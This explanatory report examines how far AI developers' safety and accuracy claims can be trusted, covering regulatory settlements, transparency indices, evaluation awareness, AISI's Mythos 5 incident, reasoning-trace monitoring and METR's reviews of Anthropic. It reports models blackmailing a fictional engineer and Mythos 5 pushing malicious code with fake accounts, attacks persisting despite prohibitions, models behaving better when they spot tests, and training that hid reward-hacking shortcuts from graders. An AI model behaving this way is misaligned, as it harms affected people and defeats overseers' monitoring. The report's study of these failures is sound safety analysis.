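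Newer products haven't ended the problem in court. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* describes an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of court cases in which someone relied on material hallucinated by AI. Of its 2,203 entries, 1,264 date from 2026. Many people evidently still file AI output without checking it, though the rising count doesn't necessarily mean the products are getting worse, since lawyers also use AI far more than they did and courts look harder for its mistakes.

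### A text detector, a weapons scanner and a hospital tool

Workado claimed that a program it sold could tell AI-written text from human writing with over 98% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had no good evidence for this. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing, but customers used it on marketing text. The model correctly identified non-academic AI-generated text about 53% of the time.

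Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. Under the FTC's final order, the company may not advertise the accuracy of its detectors without reliable evidence, and it must tell eligible customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years with some exceptions, and Workado could now face civil penalties for claims that breach it, a risk it did not face when it made its earlier claims.

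Evolv Technologies sold AI scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. The FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised that the scanners could detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022, a school's scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

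Keeping one of Evolv's two promises makes the other harder to keep. A scanner could detect all weapons by sounding an alarm for every person, or ignore all harmless belongings by never sounding one, so a claim about one kind of error means little without a figure for the other, measured at the same setting. The settlement, which the FTC filed in November 2024, required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The company did not admit wrongdoing. The BBC had investigated the claims and found them false before the FTC acted.

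Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals gave it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A test that found no severe errors would have to cover about 300,000 independent summaries, each checked by someone able to spot such an error, to support that limit with 95% confidence. The rate also depends on what counts as severe, so a company could halve it by moving half of its severe errors into a milder category.

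The Texas attorney general found Pieces' error rate "likely inaccurate" but did not publish a competing figure. According to the HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that its rate was accurate. The company also said that the industry has no common way to classify such errors by severity. If so, hospitals could not have compared its rate with a rival's, even if the rate was accurate.

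The 2024 settlement requires Pieces to explain what its measures mean and how it calculates them. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company may instead have an outside auditor substantiate them. The duty to explain is modest but useful, because a hospital that knows the definition and the number of summaries checked can judge the claim for itself.

None of the three settlements included a fine, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. A company considering whether to make a doubtful claim might conclude from these cases that the worst likely outcome is bad publicity, legal fees and an order to stop. Later sections cover driver-assistance systems and chatbots marketed as therapists, which raise the same problem with more at stake for users.

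### Badges and rankings

The publisher of a badge or ranking may have examined only what a company wrote about itself, even though the result looks more independent than an advertisement. In 2026, the news site Cybernews scored 500 AI companies from 0 to 100 for trustworthiness. According to ContentGrip's *Cybernews ranks 500 AI firms on trust, exposing gaps in data disclosure*, public reviews make up 35% of the score and security another 20%. For security, Cybernews checked whether a company had a page about trust, a reward scheme for people who report software flaws, and one of two common security certificates. A company with good paperwork and careless staff could therefore score higher on security than one with excellent private controls.

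Cybernews found that 63% of the companies didn't clearly say whether they trained models on users' data. This finding is useful because a buyer can check it by reading a company's policy, but can't check an overall trustworthiness score that way.

Formal standards are more thorough, but they often certify how a company is run rather than how its product performs, so a company with a mediocre product can legitimately earn a certificate for good management. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten standards, laws, labels and sets of tools, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, scored "strong" for giving buyers a recognisable signal.

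### What frontier developers disclose

The developers of the most capable models publish far more about them than most software companies publish about their products. A system card can run to more than a hundred pages. It usually covers the model's abilities, its refusals of harmful requests, whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, and how it behaved in staged scenarios. It usually says much less about the training data, the tests that the developer ran but left out, and how often the model fails in ordinary use. Even when a card covers a subject, it may report only one weak test, as with two leading models whose only reported bias results were BBQ accuracy scores.

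*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on 100 items of information they could publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. The fall partly reflects new questions and newly included companies, so it overstates how much any one developer cut its disclosures. A high score shows only that a company has published information, which may be wrong or may reveal a poor product.

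A developer that reports its model's faults can get bad publicity that a less open rival avoids. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it, and the finding made headlines around the world. The next month, in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few other options, so the figures don't predict behaviour in use. But anyone who had concluded from the headlines that Claude was unusually dangerous would have been comparing it with models whose makers hadn't published such a result.

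Safety commitments are harder to assess because they concern what a company will do later. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures hadn't kept up. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside reviewers have since examined part of one, as a later section describes.

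Anthropic's argument may be right, since a pause by one company need not slow the others. But the company could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have rivals. The promise hardly constrained Anthropic while its models were far from the point at which it would have to stop, and the company could rewrite the promise as that point came closer. By Spence's test, a commitment is informative only if breaking it would bring a heavy penalty. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden large developers to make materially misleading statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But developers can still change the frameworks, and $1 million is a small sum for the largest of them.

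Companies also publish reports of incidents that happened in actual use. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This count alone doesn't show how often the agents misbehave, because it also depends on how many tasks they did, how closely OpenAI watched them and what it counted as an incident. A developer that reports no incidents may have safer agents or weaker monitoring.

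Timing also affects the value of such reports. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government heard about it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The late notice still helps researchers and regulators learn from the case, but the people responsible for the portal could not respond to the breach for three months.

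The FTC is examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have harmed or misled consumers. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) then reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies. Curi's source said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing materials, incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as relayed in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The agency could therefore compare what the companies told customers with what their staff had recorded, which no outside researcher can do.

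Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A demand for documents is a way to gather evidence and does not mean that either company broke the law.

### When a company's own word deserves weight

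A company's report deserves more weight when it is specific enough for others to check. The claim "over 98% accurate" did not specify the kind of text, which was the condition that mattered most. A useful figure comes with the product version, the task, the number of trials and the definition of an error. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is a good example, because the company explained how it chose the 138 problems and published some of the faulty tests, so programmers could judge part of the evidence themselves.

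Statements against a company's interest are also more believable, since it has little reason to invent them. That audit undermined a benchmark that OpenAI had created and promoted. But an admission can be good advertising. A developer that warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is powerful. The warning may be true, but it is weaker evidence of candour than a report that the model leaked a customer's files. An honest admission can also be incomplete, since a company that publishes 19 embarrassing incidents may have left out another.

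A law firm choosing a research tool can ask for promises that would cost the vendor money if the tool were poor. It could ask to test the tool on its own past cases and publish the results, and ask for a refund if the error rate exceeds an agreed figure. A vendor might refuse for reasons unrelated to quality, such as fear of a careless test, but the firm would still have to treat the advertised accuracy as unproven and budget for a lawyer to check every citation.

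## Can a model's good behaviour under test be taken at face value?

A language model can behave differently under test than in ordinary use, even if nobody designed it to. It responds to text, and the text of a test often contains hints that it is a test, such as an invented company name or an oddly convenient temptation. Engineers who park loaded lorries on a new bridge to measure how far it bends don't have this problem, because the steel responds to the weight regardless of why the lorries are there.

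Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. The laboratory's measurements were accurate but a poor guide to emissions on the road. Investigators were eventually able to find the software responsible. A language model that behaved differently under test would have no such code to find, because it learns its behaviour from enormous amounts of text, some of which describes how people test AI.

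Suppose the payroll company gives its agent 100 staged tasks in which it could hide a mistake by altering a record, and the agent never does. There are three ways to read this clean result:

- The agent is well behaved, and would leave the records alone in real work too.
- The agent leaves the records alone when something suggests a test, but might not otherwise.
- The test missed the relevant situation. Perhaps the agent would alter a record only after three days of failed attempts, and every staged task lasted ten minutes.

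To find out which reading is right, the company would need more realistic tasks to examine the second possibility and more varied ones to examine the third, because running the same tasks another thousand times would not distinguish between the readings.

Tests also provide weaker evidence of good behaviour when the agent recognises them as tests. For example, 100 tests without misconduct support an upper limit of about 3% on the misconduct rate. If the agent mentioned in its reasoning that 70 of them might be tests, a cautious company would count only the other 30, and the limit would rise to about 10%.

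Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the third reading. The company introduced a 24-hour review of the model's conduct before using it widely in-house. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, when Anthropic monitored the model's internal use. The company was most worried about long tasks on connected computers, which were hard to test in 24 hours.

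### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This recognition may change how it behaves. Researchers can search the model's reasoning traces for remarks about a possible test, or ask it afterwards what it thinks the task was for. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues used both methods at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They gave eight recent models simulated cybersecurity tasks that were really tests of conduct. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in 2% of its traces, but identified the purpose in 45% of its answers when asked.

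The 2% leaves out any recognition that the model didn't write down. The 45% may overstate recognition during the task, because the question itself invites the model to look for a hidden purpose. A model that suspects every task of being a test would also score well on both measures, even if it couldn't tell tests from real work. To measure that ability, researchers have to include real tasks and count the false alarms. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models do state that they are in a simulation during real use.

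If a model infers that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test will then underestimate misconduct. If it infers only that the people and computers around it are simulated, it may behave worse, since nobody would get hurt, and the test will then overestimate misconduct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its misconduct in those runs is hard to interpret.

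A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. AISI therefore recommends treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

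### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's own investigation began with a similar failure. In July 2026, it was testing Mythos 5's hacking ability with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

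Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have acted as it did because it mistakenly believed the maintainer wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

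With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. Correcting the misunderstanding changed the model's answers but didn't stop the attacks, so the misunderstanding can't fully explain them.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% would be alarming for an agent with access to real systems. The rule might be more effective in practice, because developers would normally put it in the model's instructions, not in a summary of its work.

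Five of the other six models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

To find out how common this behaviour was, the researchers built 100 varied scenarios, again fully simulated. Each gave the model a permitted target and a chance to attack someone else. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to a forbidden target.

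| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping in other runs | Runs stating that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
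| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly said it stopped because of practical obstacles. A more capable model, or the same model in an easier situation, might have gone further. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than GPT-5.5 did. METR's review of Anthropic, which the next section covers, also raises the possibility that a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited.

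Opus 5.5's score is ambiguous for a different reason. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested, and models that suspected a test generally did not attack. Better training could have produced the improvement, or the newer models may just be better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. AISI says its data can't settle the matter. The newer models' awareness makes the clean result less informative, but it isn't a sign of hidden bad intentions, since a well-behaved model could notice a test too.

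### What a model says and what it does

Developers often test a model's values by asking about them. The replay experiment suggests that the answers are evidence of how the model answers questions, and that developers need separate evidence of how it behaves on long tasks. A payroll company that asks its agent whether it would ever falsify a record will almost certainly hear that it wouldn't. The question is worth asking because it could rule out an agent that defends falsification, but a denial shouldn't reassure the company much.

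One likely reason for the gap is that training in one setting may not carry over to another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found evidence of this at Anthropic when they investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed a fictional engineer. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, which was adequate for chat but not for agents that could send emails and run programs. AISI suspects a similar failure in Mythos 5 but doesn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

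The model's errors in the AISI study also tended to support the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have had the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably driven by training that rewards finishing the task.

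Carelessness is another, more innocent explanation for one-sided errors. Most hacking exercises are simulated, so a model that guessed carelessly would tend to guess "simulated". But carelessness doesn't explain why Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, or why it attacked three times after an explicit prohibition.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

The investigators learned most of this from the full reasoning traces, whereas ordinary users often see only a summary or nothing. A trace can contain a plan that the final answer leaves out, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without the traces. Separately, a trace also makes an answer more persuasive to users.

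However, a trace can omit something that affected the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old.

Omissions matter if a company relies on traces to catch misconduct. In AISI's replays, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. A monitor that searched for such reasoning would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks. A monitor may also accept invalid reasoning. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in a related incident, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify what it did.

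As with companies' statements, an admission in a trace is stronger evidence than a denial. If the payroll agent writes that it will alter a record to hide an error, and then does so, the company has strong evidence that the agent meant to deceive. A trace that contains only sensible remarks about tax codes is much weaker evidence that the agent is honest.

### How training can spoil a signal

A trace is even weaker evidence if developers train the model to produce traces that look good. In October 2026, Google described an accidental case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a good grade without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

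Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 6 on average, and the grader deducts 5 points if the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut the model mentions now earns 5, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still earns 10. Training favours whatever scores highest, so it pushes the model towards unmentioned shortcuts, even if nobody intends this and the model has no plan to deceive.

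Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts in some set of tasks at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46, roughly four times as many as at the start.

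In a comparable run, after Google had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty was probably the cause. The evidence comes from one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has disclosed a similar accident, in which an error exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to its grading code in about 8% of one type of training episode.

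Tests of conduct can also lose their value when a model is trained on scenarios that resemble them. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to three existing tests, which give a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

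Training directly on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. A buyer shown that 1% might therefore wrongly conclude that the model was now safe. The developer had solved little of the problem and lost a way of detecting it. This resembles the contamination of programming benchmarks, except that the model need only have seen cases like those in the test.

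Kutasov and colleagues got a better result from training material that looked nothing like the tests. They wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations reduced misconduct on the original tests as much as training on 28 times as much text made up of test-like examples, and the model also did better on a separate audit. Its good score on the original tests is stronger evidence because it had not been trained on similar examples.

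Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues. Anthropic ran these experiments itself, on older models, and a model might recognise an automated audit as a test. Buyers therefore have reason to ask whether the developer trained the model on cases like those in the test, and to give more weight to tests that the developer kept out of training.

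### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research tries to learn what a neural network is doing from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It could help researchers tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because they can look for recognition that the model doesn't put into words.

Researchers can check whether a model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. They record the network's internal activity while it reads obvious tests and ordinary requests, find a pattern that is strong for the tests and weak for the requests, and suppress that pattern during a test of conduct. If misconduct rises, recognition of the test was probably contributing to the good behaviour. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misconduct rose in some tests. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at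 Google DeepMind, calls the work influential in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Such an experiment is more direct than asking the model, but a pattern that appears during obvious tests may also represent something else, such as fiction or danger. Suppressing it could then change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing. Researchers can check for this by suppressing unrelated patterns for comparison, but they have no definitive list of what each pattern means.

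In the same talk, Nanda describes the Google DeepMind team's shift to a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers test their methods on measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems in today's models. Success on such a task can show that a tool is useful even if nobody can fully explain how the model works.

A monitoring tool could check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful actions while the model works. Such a monitor can be useful but too unreliable to serve as the main defence. Suppose it detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of an agent's million actions are harmful, the monitor detects 90 of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Staff would have to review more than 100 alarms for each harmful action it detected, and ten harmful actions would still get through. A company using the monitor would also need other protections,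 such as limits on what the agent can do.

Developers could also spoil these tools by training models to satisfy them, as Google did by accident with written reasoning. The payroll company can't use most of these tools itself, because a customer who rents a model over the internet has no access to its internal activity and often can't see its full reasoning. It has to rely on reports from the developer or from outsiders the developer has allowed to examine the model.

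## Who checks developers' safety claims, and what can they find out?

The payroll company can't read a developer's training records or question its engineers, so it depends on people who can. Some work for the developer, some for its customers or suppliers, and a few for none of these.

In an *internal review*, the developer's staff check a claim. They know the systems best and can see almost everything, but a critical finding could embarrass their employer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a separate one by METR.

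A customer or contractor can also check a developer's safety claims. A bank that tests an agent before buying it will look hard for faults that could cost it money, but it has less reason to look for faults that could harm other people, and it usually keeps the results to itself. When a developer hires a contractor, the developer chooses which questions the contractor investigates.

A *third-party audit* is an examination by a body independent of both the developer and its customers. Preparing for one can itself uncover problems the developer missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and found three. Anthropic later disclosed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only while assembling material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident. The company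 then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

### From scope to follow-up

Suppose the developer of the payroll agent claims that its monitoring software catches at least 95% of the agent's attempts to alter a record without permission. An audit of that claim would have seven steps:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the *scope*, such as version 3 of the agent and its monitor, as payroll customers use them.
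2. They set the *criteria*. They might define an attempt as any change that no manager approved, and count it as caught if the monitor raises an alarm within an hour. They do this before testing, so that neither side can adjust the definitions to suit the results.
3. They settle the auditor's *access* to the software, records and staff, and what the auditor may publish.
4. The auditor carries out the *tests*. It secretly plants 200 attempts, and the monitor catches 180, or 90%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 85% and 93%, so the claim fails.
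5. The auditor writes up its *findings*, separating what it observed from what the company told it. The company may correct factual errors.
6. *Publication* follows, in full or with some material removed.
7. In the *follow-up*, the developer improves the monitor and the auditor plants 200 new attempts. The old ones would be a poor test, because the developer could have tuned the monitor to catch them.

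The second step is the hardest for the most capable models. Financial auditors can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Most outside reviews of these developers are therefore more like peer review of a scientific paper than a financial audit.

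### What each level of access can reveal

Stephen Casper and colleagues set out the main levels of access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). The table uses their categories and adds interviews with staff.

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone ("black-box") | Error rates and harmful answers on the auditor's own questions | Rare failures, and good behaviour that depends on recognising a test |
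| Some inner workings, such as the probability of each possible next word ("grey-box") | How close the model came to giving a different answer | Most of the process that produced the answer |
| Full model internals ("white-box") | Weaknesses that the auditor can calculate; abilities that extra training brings out | How the developer trained the model, and what most of the internal numbers mean |
| Training data, code, documents and logs ("outside-the-box") | Whether the developer trained the model on cases like the test; accidents in training; incidents in real use | Decisions that nobody wrote down, and records that the company left out |
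| Staff interviews | Skipped tests, ignored warnings and pressure to release | Anything that staff don't know or are afraid to mention |

An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which wording will get past its safeguards. An auditor with access to the internals can calculate which change to the prompt most increases the chance of a forbidden answer, make that change and repeat. The auditor can also train the model a little further, as could anyone who stole it. If brief training removes a model's refusal to explain how to make a poison, the auditor learns whether the model had the knowledge all along.

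Evaluators with white-box access still need the records. For example, Google accidentally penalized written reasoning during training, a mistake that would be hard to discover from the finished model but easy to see in the training code. The UK AI Security Institute also could not confirm from Mythos 5's reasoning traces alone that training had caused the attacks.

Developers worry that giving auditors wider access will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work through a controlled connection or on the developer's premises, under legal agreements like those that bind financial auditors.

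In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside auditing, published *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper proposes that auditors get deep access to confidential information and examine the whole company as well as its models, including its security and internal use of AI. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A buyer who read that a model had passed an audit could then ask at which level. The fourth level can't be reached yet because some of the technical methods it needs don't exist.

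### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is one of the most detailed safety claims a developer has published. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long, and Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". *Misalignment* means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, and the rating covers the risk, as of July 2026, that this would lead to catastrophic harm.

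The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list eight claims that make up the argument. In outline, the most important are:

- The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do serious harm without being noticed.
- The expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects the model's behaviour in general, is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models and its tests of their conduct.
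- Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations would probably do little harm.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent it.

Anthropic also listed ways the argument could fail. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, or their abilities might jump suddenly as they grow.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's reasoning and evidence without running new tests on the models. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's comments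 but did not alter its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples withheld from the public one, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

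It may seem odd to accept a conclusion and reject most of the argument for it, but a little probability shows how this can be reasonable. A misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it is able to. It must also have a harmful aim, act on it and get past the safeguards. So

chance of catastrophe = chance that the model is able × chance that it tries and succeeds, if able

The second factor can't exceed 1, so the chance of catastrophe can't exceed the first factor. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe. The reviewer can then put the risk at 1% or less while knowing nothing about the model's aims. If a later model has a 40% chance of being able, the same reasoning limits the risk only to 40%, and the evidence about aims and safeguards has to do the rest of the work. METR found that evidence inadequate. (These percentages are invented;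 METR did not publish any such calculation.)

METR's agreement therefore covers the models of July 2026 and can't simply be extended to their more capable successors. A customer who remembered only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss this limit, and probably also assume that METR had endorsed Anthropic's monitoring.

METR had reached a similar verdict in a review published in May 2026. The review assessed an earlier Anthropic argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's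 release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

### More access, more redaction

METR had much better access for its next two publications, both from 5 November 2026. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

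Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the second of these, saying that the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

| METR publication | What METR examined | Redactions by Anthropic | METR's conclusion |
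|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | None | Risk probably low, but the report is far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| Automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive other data | Right to redact; METR describes any omissions that mattered | Risk low, but the models may have crossed the early warning threshold |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Similar high-level access | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Main conclusions published without most of their strongest support |

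Readers can follow all of the October reasoning, but it relies on what Anthropic chose to include in its own report. METR saw far more information for the November assessments, but readers have to rely more on METR's word. Cotra is concerned that a field can't develop safety standards if it relies on judgements that outsiders can't examine.

Access and openness don't always conflict this much. METR ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A possible compromise is to let a second, unconnected reviewer read the confidential evidence and publish whether it supports the first reviewer's conclusions.

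### Who pays, who opens the door and who can speak?

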